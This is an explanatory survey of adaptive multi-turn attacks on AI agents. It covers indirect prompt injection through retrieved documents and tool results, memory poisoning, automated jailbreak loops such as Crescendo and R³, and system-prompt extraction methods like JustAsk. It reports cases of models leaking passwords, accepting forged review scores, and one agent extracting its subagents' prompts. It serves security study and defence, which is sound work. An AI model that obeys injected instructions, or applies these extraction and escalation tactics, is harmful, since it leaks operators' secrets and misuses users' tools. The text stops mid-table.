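# Multi-turn adaptive attacks on AI agents that retrieve documents and use tools

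## What parts of an AI agent can an attacker reach?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before it acts again. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email and write code. This work requires private documents to search and tools that take actions, such as a refund system or an outgoing mailbox. An attacker with no login to any of these may still reach them by feeding text to the agent. If the text has no effect, the attacker can study the response, change the wording and try again. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to the target's behaviour or to the known design of its defence. The usual aims are to read the agent's hidden instructions, extract the documents it can search, or use its tools to harm their owner.

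How far an attacker gets depends on which text they can write and which of the agent's outputs they can see. Both change from step to step, even in a routine request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that her kettle broke after three weeks and asks for a refund. In the model's input, her message comes after a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the shop's developer wrote and that users usually cannot see. The system prompt might set a limit on refunds and describe the available tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds.

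The agent also needs the shop's returns policy. Companies can have many such documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-support agents, simulates a bank with roughly 700 interlinked documents. Developers avoid pasting all of them into every input by using *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches the stored passages most relevant to a request and adds them to the input before the model answers.

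Software cuts each document into chunks in advance and passes each chunk through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A *vector store* is a database that holds the embeddings with their texts and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of a query. In OpenAI's *File search* tool, the default chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), neighbouring chunks share 400 tokens, and each embedding has 256 numbers.

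When the customer's message arrives, the software embeds it too and compares it with the stored chunks. A common measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query $q$ and a chunk $d$, each with $m$ numbers,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. *Top-k retrieval* ranks the chunks by score and adds the k highest to the model's input. OpenAI illustrates the difference from keyword search with a question about the moon. A sentence that mentions July 1969 shares no words with the question but has a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about a moon cake has the largest word overlap, at 40%, but a cosine similarity of only 28%.

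Developers can refine the ranking, for instance by setting a minimum score or mixing in keyword matches through OpenAI's *Retrieval* interface. But the formula does not account for who wrote a chunk or whether it is true, so a hostile passage about broken kettles can rank as high as the official policy.

With the policy in its input, the model requests the order record. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a *tool call*, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The shop's software runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. In the kettle case, the model looks up the order, requests the refund, reads the confirmation and writes a reply. Some agents then save a note, perhaps that this customer had a faulty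 kettle, which a future session may retrieve much as it would a policy document.

| Step | Who can write the text | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | The model; normally not the user |
| User message | The user | The user, the model and the operator |
| Embedding of the query | Software, from the user's words | Software only |
| Search of the vector store | Nobody directly, but authors of stored text affect the ranking | Software, which gets chunks, scores and file names |
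| Retrieved text | Whoever wrote the document: staff, customers, outside websites | The model; the user if the reply quotes it |
| Tool call | The model | The operator's software; sometimes the user |
| Tool result | The system behind the tool, plus anyone who typed into its records | The model; the user through the reply |
| Reply | The model | The user |
| Saved memory | The model or the software, from the conversation | Later sessions; the user if the product displays it |

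Retrieved text and tool results are the two rows that tend to surprise people. An order record looks like the shop's own data, but it may contain a gift message or courier's note that a stranger typed.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

All of these sources reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In the layout OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, special markers open and close each message, and a label gives the message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model writes its answer, a single string contains the general settings, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the returned weather data. The model continues that string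 by predicting the next token.

OpenAI ranks roles for when instructions conflict, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom. The model has to apply that ranking itself, based on its training. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is data so that the database engine never executes it. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap.

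Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell looked for the partition inside the models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrapped identical web text in different role labels, so that only the labels varied, and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from a model's internal activations. They then labelled text in the style of a model's private reasoning as user text. Style outweighed the label in gpt-oss-20b, where the classifier gave the text an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That second result is a correlation, and the method needs internal activations, which closed commercial models do not expose. The findings are consistent with what David C describes from the outside.

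*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. *AgentVisor* (2026) provides notation for its two forms. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and adds a malicious instruction $\delta$ to the query $I_u$, which becomes $I_u \oplus \delta$. In *indirect* injection, the user's query is innocent, and the attacker adds $\delta$ to some external text $C$ that the agent later reads, which becomes $C \oplus \delta$. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. In both forms, $\delta$ is in the same token sequence as the developer's instructions.

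Attacks can do more harm when an agent has tools. In their survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), Xu, Zhuang and colleagues compare the agent to a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf, so a small change in which instruction it follows can lead to a data leak or a payment.

### The malicious user and the outsider

A malicious user talks to the agent directly. In the shop, this could be someone who opens a chat and claims a refund on another person's order. They write the user message and often some of the stored text too, since a support ticket or product review may end up in the vector store. When an attempt fails, they can use the agent's reply to write the next message. A refusal may include the rule that blocked the request, a partial answer shows which part went through, and an error message may expose the name of a tool.

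An outside attacker controls only content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. *CounterSteer* (2026) specifies that this attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's turn, the tool definitions or the model's settings. The attacker can still try to make the agent call a tool of their choice, or call the legitimate tool with one argument changed. In the kettle case, changing an argument would send a real refund to the wrong account.

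An outside attacker often learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, because the agent replies only to the customer. The search may not have returned the planted text, the model may have read it and carried on with its task, or the software may have blocked the tool call. Each failure requires a different correction, and the attacker cannot tell which one occurred. Success is easier to notice because a stolen file, for example, has to reach a place the attacker can check.

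Published experiments often grant the outsider more than this. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker sees neither the system prompt nor the user's request but can watch the agent's visible actions and revise the text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system's design, and separates attackers who know the user's exact task from those who do not. These assumptions are sensible for a defender who wants a worst case, and some outsiders can approximate them by practicing on their own copy of the product. Still, success rates from such experiments probably overstate what an outsider could achieve without this knowledge or any feedback from the system.

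Attacks can succeed more often when an agent is also talking to an innocent user. For *DUMA-Bench* (2026), Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues tested 14 models from five families on 35 tasks, some involving customer records and refunds. In many of the tasks, the hostile text was in documents, colleagues' notes or tool descriptions. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of runs when the agent worked alone and in 41.1% when a simulated user took part, although that user mostly played an ordinary customer or co-worker. Aleksandrov and colleagues acknowledge that the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the conversation may account for only part of the rise.

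David C advises operators to log tool calls and respond to failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several tries before an attack works.

### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

A *turn* is one exchange, a *session* is one conversation whose history the agent keeps, and an *attempt* is one try at the attacker's goal. Researchers use "multi-turn" loosely for attacks that are spread over time in different ways.

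An attacker can escalate within a single session by splitting a request over several turns, each harmless enough to pass. The agent's earlier answers become part of the input for its next one. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss the attack, but the operator has a record of the whole exchange.

An attacker who is refused can keep starting new sessions and improving the wording, and the agent will have no record of the earlier attempts. Even the same wording may work, because models usually choose tokens partly at random and can refuse a request once and grant it later.

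The attacker can also plant content that takes effect later. Xu and colleagues describe poisoned entries in memories and vector stores that lie dormant and resurface as trusted context in another session. The attacker need not be present then, and a customer may trigger the entry by asking an ordinary question. A malicious user can combine planting with escalation and fresh sessions. An outsider can usually only plant content, and must plant more text to try again.

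### What a success rate counts

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal within a stated number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues write it out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). In slightly simplified form, for $n$ goals and up to $K$ attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ attempts at goal } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

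The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If every attempt at a goal has the same independent chance $p$ of success, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%.

Real attempts may not be independent or equally hard, so a single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) doesn't determine the ASR over several attempts. For example, a single-attempt ASR of 5% rises to about 40% after ten tries if every goal has an independent 5% chance on each try, but stays at 5% if 5% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do. An attacker who learns between tries may produce a different result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers choose the attempt budgets before the test and report results for the whole sequence.

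The number of attempts is even more ambiguous in conversations. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) explains that researchers can count each conversation as one attempt, judging only the final reply, or count every turn as an attempt. Five conversations of ten turns each are five attempts by the first method and fifty by the second. The 41.1% from DUMA-Bench is instead a share of individual runs, so it doesn't count a goal as reached just because one of several tries succeeded.

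An attack's measured success rate depends on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to the model Qwen3-8B. The attack success rate was 96% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 0% when a second language model scored whether the answers were specific and convincing. With an older model, Vicuna-7B, they checked the responses by hand and found that most just translated the request back into English.

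An attack on an agent can be judged more reliably when the attacker's goal is an action. In one set of DUMA-Bench tasks, a program inspects the refund log and counts any refund issued without an identity check as a successful attack, whatever the agent told the customer. A leak in the text of a reply isn't recorded in a log, so Aleksandrov and colleagues still use a language model to judge those cases.

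## How does an attacker learn from failed attempts, and how much does it help?

Suppose the shop's agent refuses the malicious user's refund claim because the email address does not match the account. The user can give an excuse for the mismatch in the next message, and if the agent then asks for a delivery postcode, the user has discovered another check. Researchers automate this trial and error by having a second language model play the attacker. They can then rerun the same attack with and without that model's memory to measure how much of the attack's success comes from learning and how much from trying many times.

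### Propose, score, select, update

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker *proposes* candidate texts, *scores* each one by how close the target's response came to the goal, *selects* the most promising, and *updates* the process that produces the next candidates. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences by running this loop with four kinds of attacker.

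| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a language model | A model rewrites earlier attempts | Another model gives a number and written criticism | Keep promising attempts in a database | Show some of them to the rewriting model |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes a text, reads the response and tries again | A formula written for each defence gives a reward | Count the best of five tries | Shift the attacker model's weights towards what earned more reward |
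| Gradient method | Calculate which token changes should help most | Measure how likely the target is to give the wanted output | Keep the best replacements | Insert them and repeat |
| People | Write or edit a text | Watch the agent and read the result of an automatic check | Keep the texts that worked | Revise by hand |

The search attacker keeps what it learns from earlier attempts as text in its input. Some versions arrange the attempts as a tree, following several variations at once and dropping the branches that score badly. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights, so what it learns also affects how it approaches the next target. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five tries for each test case and used the scores to adjust the weights. The gradient method needs access to the target's internals, and Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text because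 a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects.

Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, which is far more feedback than an outside attacker normally gets. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so people kept revising attacks that already worked.

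Many of these techniques come from three older *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In PAIR (October 2023), an attacker model sends a prompt, reads the response and a judge's score, and writes a better prompt. The target doesn't see the earlier prompts, so *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists PAIR as a single-turn attack even though it allows PAIR five queries. TAP (December 2023) added the tree search. Crescendo (April 2024) stays in one conversation, starts with harmless questions and escalates by building on the target's own answers. After a refusal, it removes the failed exchange and tries again.

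Crescendo still sometimes works on later models. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They allowed at most ten interactions per request and counted a success only if three automated judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and on 18.3% with GPT-5.

### Fifteen rounds against a model that starts afresh

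Someone attacking an agent usually wants a particular decision or secret, rather than the forbidden text that a jailbreak produces. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested such attacks in 21 scenarios. Each scenario gives a defending model a job, marks where the attacker's text goes, and includes a program that checks the output. In one, the model decides whether a conference should accept a paper with low review scores, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its input. Eleven scenarios involve indirect prompt injection and six involve leaks of private data. Of the other four, two involve insecure output, one involves an unapproved software package, and one involves the extraction of hidden instructions.

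Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for nine pairings. Jain and colleagues ran five battles per scenario and pairing, 945 in total, mostly in April 2026. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds and stopped at the first success. The defender started every round in a fresh session with no record of earlier rounds, while the attacker kept its earlier texts, the defender's replies and feedback from the checking program.

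Because Jain and colleagues saved every battle, they could also work out what the attack success rate would have been with fewer rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

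The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. The rates also depend on the scoring. A broader check that looks for protected strings anywhere in the output finds 152 successes instead of 108. In a conference abstract about the same benchmark, Jain and colleagues report rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

The choice of attacker mattered more than the choice of defender. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. Jain and colleagues point out that a model may refuse to write some attacks, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at finding them. Using all three attackers also revealed more weaknesses. Together they found 53 different successful texts against Gemini, compared with 24 for the best single attacker, but they used three times as many battles.

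Results also differed widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, attackers got the previous user's password from Opus 30 times, from GPT-5.4 six times and from Gemini three times. The order reversed in the conference paper scenario, where Gemini wrongly accepted the paper 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. In one transcript, Opus declined to share the password and then printed it while explaining how to encode special characters in a database address. In another, Gemini accepted the paper after the attacker added invented "corrected" review scores to the rebuttal.

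The samples are small, with only five battles for most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender, and Jain and colleagues chose the follow-up scenarios after seeing the first results. They had also used test runs on GPT models to select and revise scenarios, which may have influenced the kinds of weakness that the benchmark contains. Unlike the agents in DUMA-Bench, the defenders had no live tools or document retrieval, so they could only describe actions, such as unlocking a door, in text.

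### Is it learning or repetition?

Most of the rise from about 1% to 17% could come from repetition rather than learning. With 15 independent tries at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is already $1-0.99^{15}$, or about 14%. The zeros in the first row of the table don't rule out this explanation. A fixed chance of about 0.7% per round would be enough to reach GPT-5.4's 9.5% after 15 rounds, and at that rate 315 first rounds would produce no successes about one time in eight.

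The timing of the successes suggests learning more strongly. Across all 945 battles, attackers succeeded three times in round 1 and 32 times in rounds 2 and 3 combined. If the chance of success were the same in every round, rounds 2 and 3 would have added only about six. Attackers may learn a lot from the first reply, or they may just open with a weak attempt, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

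Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the 15 attempts but removed the attacker's memory of them. Opus and GPT-5.4 each played both attacker and defender across three scenarios, for 36 battles in each condition. Attackers won 13 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they couldn't. Both groups had the same number of attempts, so repetition can't explain the difference. If memory made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

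The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence. Zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.6%. In two of the 13 wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is hardly a security failure. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins and GPT-5.4 in the other two, so some models seem to make much better use of the same kind of history.

Memory lets an attacker both learn why an attempt failed and avoid writing the same text again. An attacker with no memory might send nearly the same message 15 times, and we can't tell from this control how much of the gap comes from that repetition.

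Variety alone can help an attacker considerably, at least for jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming, which prepares a list of different strategies in advance, with Crescendo, which has one general strategy. They used only the part of each attack that writes the prompts and kept the rest the same. Crescendo's prompt generator sampled words more randomly, so each run took a different path. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates.

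They also found that some published gains came from larger budgets. X-Teaming succeeded on 56.6% of requests with GPT-5 under its original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions, but on 31.8% with ten interactions and no restarts. Crescendo barely changed, at 24.1% and 24.8%. Comparing two attacks therefore reveals little about learning unless both get the same number of tries.

### What is worth remembering

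Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, looked more closely at which memories help. In their method, R³, one language model attacks, a second is the target, a third evaluates the target's responses and a fourth keeps notes. A round goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes a message using only the notes, and the target replies.
2. The evaluator decides whether the attack has succeeded, gives the reply a risk score from 0 to 100 and explains its judgement briefly.
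3. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the software deletes the exchange from the conversation that it sends to the target.
4. The note-keeper records what the attacker tried, what went wrong and which directions remain open, even when the software has deleted the exchange.

The target's earlier refusal is therefore missing from its input, but the attacker still has the reason for it. Deleting an exchange is easy through a programming interface, because the client sends the whole conversation with every request and can leave parts out. A customer using a shop's chat window usually can't do this, but opening a new session has a similar effect.

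Novikova and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and gave every version the same limit of 20 queries per run. They counted a goal as reached if at least one of five runs succeeded.

| Version | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.1% |
| Failed exchanges deleted; attacker sees the remaining conversation and the evaluator's reasons | 48.3% |
| Failed exchanges deleted; attacker keeps no record of them | 36.1% |
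| Attacker keeps notes; failed exchanges stay in the target's conversation | 35.6% |

Telling the attacker why each attempt failed raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, from 36.1% to 48.3%. This comparison is cleaner than one that removes the whole history, because both versions delete the same kind of exchange and allow the same number of retries. It also partly answers the objection that multi-turn attacks succeed mainly through repeated sampling. The last row suggests that the attacker's notes are of little use while the target can still see its own refusals.

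The written reason for a failure helps the attacker, but the risk score turned out to be a poor guide. On the HarmBench requests, attacks that got past a score of 20 were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without success later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. The rule for deleting exchanges probably contributes, because almost nothing can beat a score of 90, so the attacker uses up its retries on rejected messages.

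The success rates are historical because the targets were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment in the table used only GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 model, and the same judge model supplied both the risk scores and the verdicts on success. Success rates can also differ enormously between set-ups. Novikova and colleagues ran Crescendo against GPT-4o on 90 HarmBench requests, and their stronger attacker model succeeded on 6.7% of them in five runs, while Zhang and colleagues got 67.3% with a smaller budget. The comparison between versions of R³ is more informative than any single rate, but it concerns harmful text, and nobody has shown that the same gain applies to stealing data from an agent.

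### When the defender remembers too

Jain and colleagues tested whether attacks succeed more often when the defender cannot see earlier rounds. They used Opus as the attacker against three defenders in three scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when every round was a fresh session, and in 17 of 54 when the defender kept the conversation.

Nearly all of that improvement came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes and must not include a certain account number. Successes there fell from 13 to one of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at five in the conference scenario. One guess is that seeing several versions of the same meeting notes helps the defender notice that something is wrong.

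In those 17 successful battles, the attacker's instructions still described the defender as having no memory of earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues told the attacker that it was in a continuing conversation, it won only eight of 54 battles. In these tests, gradual persuasion in one session was less effective than repeated attempts in new sessions, although a better conversational attacker might reverse that result.

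An operator can't make an attacker stay in one session, however, so the defender's memory helps only if it carries over when the attacker opens a new chat. Novikova and colleagues suggest that operators keep their own record of refused exchanges and show a summary to the model or to a monitoring system. They have not tested the idea, and an attacker with several accounts could presumably partly evade it.

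### Reusing what worked

An attacker who has found a successful text may be able to reuse it without learning anything new. Jain and colleagues resent the message sequences from 62 successful battles, unchanged, to all three models. Each message went to a fresh session, and each sequence got three trials per model. The attacks succeeded again on the model they had originally beaten in 125 of 186 trials (67%), and on the other two models in 44 of 372 (12%).

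Practising on a private copy of a product should therefore work well if the copy runs the same model, and it may work for some other models too. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but the reverse worked in only six of 114. Even on the original model, proven sequences failed a third of the time, so an attacker sometimes needs to try again.

General tactics may carry over better than exact wording. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Mastermind, a system that practises on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It reviews the conversation and revises its plan after a failure, and when an attempt succeeds, it writes a short description of the tactic without topic details. Against a new target, it looks up tactics that worked on similar requests and recombines them if they fail.

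Mastermind succeeded on 60% of 200 HarmBench requests with GPT-5, compared with 44% for X-Teaming, the best of the four older attacks tested. The part of Mastermind that writes the messages succeeded on 30% of a 50-request sample when used alone. The full system adapts to each new target and starts again after failures, so stored tactics probably explain only part of its success.

### A paragraph that stops some attacks

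Several successful attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* relied on a late addition that claimed to overrule the original information. As a simple defence, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later addenda or certifications that contradict the main text. Opus then attacked all three models in six scenarios, with and without the paragraph. The paragraph reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 battles (40.7%) to 70 of 270 (25.9%).

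| Scenario | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper with forged scores | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Game merchant and a fake game master | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Supplier's security assessment | 6 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Tasks from meeting notes | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Approval of vulnerable code | 33 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Previous user's password | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

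The two scenarios with fabricated authority account for 23 of the 40 prevented attacks. Even an attacker with 15 rounds of feedback found no way around the paragraph in those scenarios. The smaller drops in the next three rows could be due to chance. Results in the password scenario didn't change, which makes sense because an attacker who asks for help with a database address isn't contradicting anything. Keeping the password out of the model's input would be a more reliable fix.

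The paragraph could also cause problems in ordinary use, because genuine corrections often come late and contradict what came before. Jain and colleagues checked whether the paragraph made answers on ten ordinary topics less helpful. A judge model rated 22 of 30 answers helpful without it and 23 of 30 with it, but a test this small could easily miss a problem with corrections.

Developers can change much more than one paragraph. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, teams wrote their own prompts and surrounding software for the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and attackers had up to ten rounds. Excluding two teams whose software often failed, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the best defence and 32.2% against the worst. Teams with safer defences did about as well as the others on ordinary requests, although the records don't confirm that each team used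 the same version of its software in both tests.

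## How are hidden system prompts recovered, and can they be protected?

The teams in that competition wrote part of their defence into the system prompt. An attacker who can read the prompt knows which requests the agent should refuse and which exceptions the rules allow, so recovering it helps prepare a larger attack.

Researchers define prompt recovery differently. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) defines "leakage" as any unauthorised reconstruction, from an exact copy to a text that matches only in meaning. Other researchers count only exact matches, so their success rates aren't comparable with those from looser tests.

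### What a system prompt contains

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, sort the contents of system prompts into the agent's role, output format, tools, working steps and safety rules. A simple persona is about 100 tokens long, while some commercial prompts exceed 4,000. One of their test prompts, for a warehouse stock bot, lists three tools with their arguments and includes an instruction to check the demand forecast when fewer than ten units remain, then reorder if demand is high. Anyone who reads this prompt learns which tool creates a purchase order and what triggers the order.

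The shop's prompt would help a fraudster in the same way. If it lets the agent refund up to £50 without a manager's approval, the fraudster can claim £49. A competitor might use the prompt to copy the product.

Some prompts also contain private data or credentials that should never be there. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. They sent each application a fixed set of known extraction queries, ten times each, and 81.0% to 93.5% of applications leaked their prompts, depending on the platform. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked. Of the leaked prompts, 4.7% included text from private documents, 2.9% included the developer's personal details, and 1.6% included credentials such as API keys, which are passwords that one program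 uses to access another. Credentials leaked from about 17 applications, including a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to its mapping service.

Yang and colleagues confirmed some leaks with the developers. For the rest, they required at least seven of ten replies to have similar content and two researchers to agree.

### A two-turn attack from 2024

An early multi-turn extraction attack needed only two messages. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, built a question-answering system whose input contained instructions and two retrieved documents. In the first message, the attacker asked an ordinary question and added a request to print everything above it. In the second, the attacker claimed the model had forgotten to do so and repeated the request.

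Across ten models, the average attack success rate was 17.7% in the first turn and 86.2% in the second. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. An attack succeeded if the reply reproduced at least 90% of either the instructions or the documents, so some of these leaks included none of the instructions.

The false accusation accounted for much of the attack's success. On a smaller set of runs, a second message that only repeated the request succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% when it also accused the model of forgetting. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong.

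They also tested seven defences that need no access to the model's internals. The most effective against the first message was a separate model that rewrote the user's input before the main model saw it. It kept the ordinary question and dropped the request to leak, which brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The second message contained no ordinary question, so the rewriter often reworded the attack and passed it on. With all seven defences in place, the second message still succeeded 5.3% of the time against the commercial models and 59.8% against the open ones.

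These rates are historical because the models date from 2024 or earlier. The attack was also fairly rigid, since the attacker sent the same kind of second message whatever the model replied.

### How JustAsk chooses its next attempt

In *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a coding agent that uses earlier results to choose each next strategy from a set of 28. In 14 of them, it sends a single message, for example asking for the instructions in another format or language, claiming to be an auditor, or inviting the model to reflect on its own guidelines. The other 14 take several turns. In one, the attacker starts with a small question that the model will answer and gradually asks for more.

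The researchers wrote all 28 strategies in advance, so JustAsk learns only which of them to use. It gives each strategy $s$ a score called an *upper confidence bound*:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s)=\bar r_s+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar r_s$ is the share of attempts with strategy $s$ that succeeded, $n_s$ is the number of attempts with that strategy, and $N$ is the number of attempts across all strategies. The second term is a bonus for strategies the attacker has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus, and Zheng and colleagues set it to $\sqrt2$.

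Suppose the attacker has made 20 attempts. One strategy succeeded in four of ten and another failed in both of its two:

$$0.4+\sqrt2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{10}}\approx1.17 \qquad\qquad 0+\sqrt2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2}}\approx1.73$$

The second strategy scores higher because two failures are weak evidence that it doesn't work, so the attacker tries it again. If it fails three more times, its score drops to about 1.12, and the attacker switches to the first strategy, which then scores about 1.19.

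Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 models in January 2026, with up to 20 attempts per model, and report success on all of them. The scoring rule can't have contributed much to that result, because in its usual form it tries every option once before comparing them, and 20 attempts don't cover 28 strategies. It was also rarely necessary, since by their count 33 of the models responded to a single request to describe their own guidelines. The other eight, mostly from the GPT family, took several turns.

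### What the 100% measures

Zheng and colleagues didn't know the true prompts of most of these models, so they measured whether the answers agreed. They converted the answers into embeddings and calculated two cosine similarities, one between repeated attempts with the same strategy and one between attempts with different strategies. The average of the two is the *consistency score*, and they counted a model as a success if its score was 0.7 or above.

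A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on the strategy, but it still scored 0.77 and counted as a success.

Zheng and colleagues classify 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning they contain a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm. Only 2% reproduce actual prompt text. Most models could probably write such a description from their training alone, and two of them will have similar embeddings. In one of the paper's examples, two such descriptions score 0.891.

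They chose the threshold after looking at the scores, and the success rate depends heavily on it. The rate falls to 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

A more basic problem is that some of the models Zheng and colleagues attacked may have had no hidden prompt to recover. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one programming interface, and developers who use such an interface normally supply the system prompt themselves. The attack on GPT-5.2-codex took 11 turns and ended when the model wrote a complete template that the attacker had requested as a fictional example. Without the true prompt, nobody can tell how much of that template was made up.

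### Comparisons with known prompts

The better evidence comes from cases where the recovered prompt can be checked against the real one. xAI has published the system prompt of its model Grok, and the version JustAsk recovered had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The recovered version included details that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as the prompt's markup tags and subscription information.

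Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the most detailed case. It consists of a main agent and several subagents, each with its own system prompt. The main agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, disclosed its prompt when Zheng and colleagues simply asked for it. The subagents refused at first, so the researchers told the main agent to use extraction strategies on them, and it persuaded them to answer. The five recovered prompts total 6,973 tokens, including 1,707 for the main agent. The researchers compared one subagent's recovered prompt with a copy that other people had obtained by taking apart the published software. The similarity was 0.94, and both versions contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. The extraction was therefore real, but the prompt was not well hidden, because anyone could find it in the downloadable package.

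JustAsk scored lower on some other products, with 0.872 on Google's Gemini command-line tool and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex. Both tools' prompts are available in their source code.

Researchers can also use known prompts to test whether the scoring rule helps. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt and compared several attackers by how similar each one's best reconstruction was to the original.

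| Attacker | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
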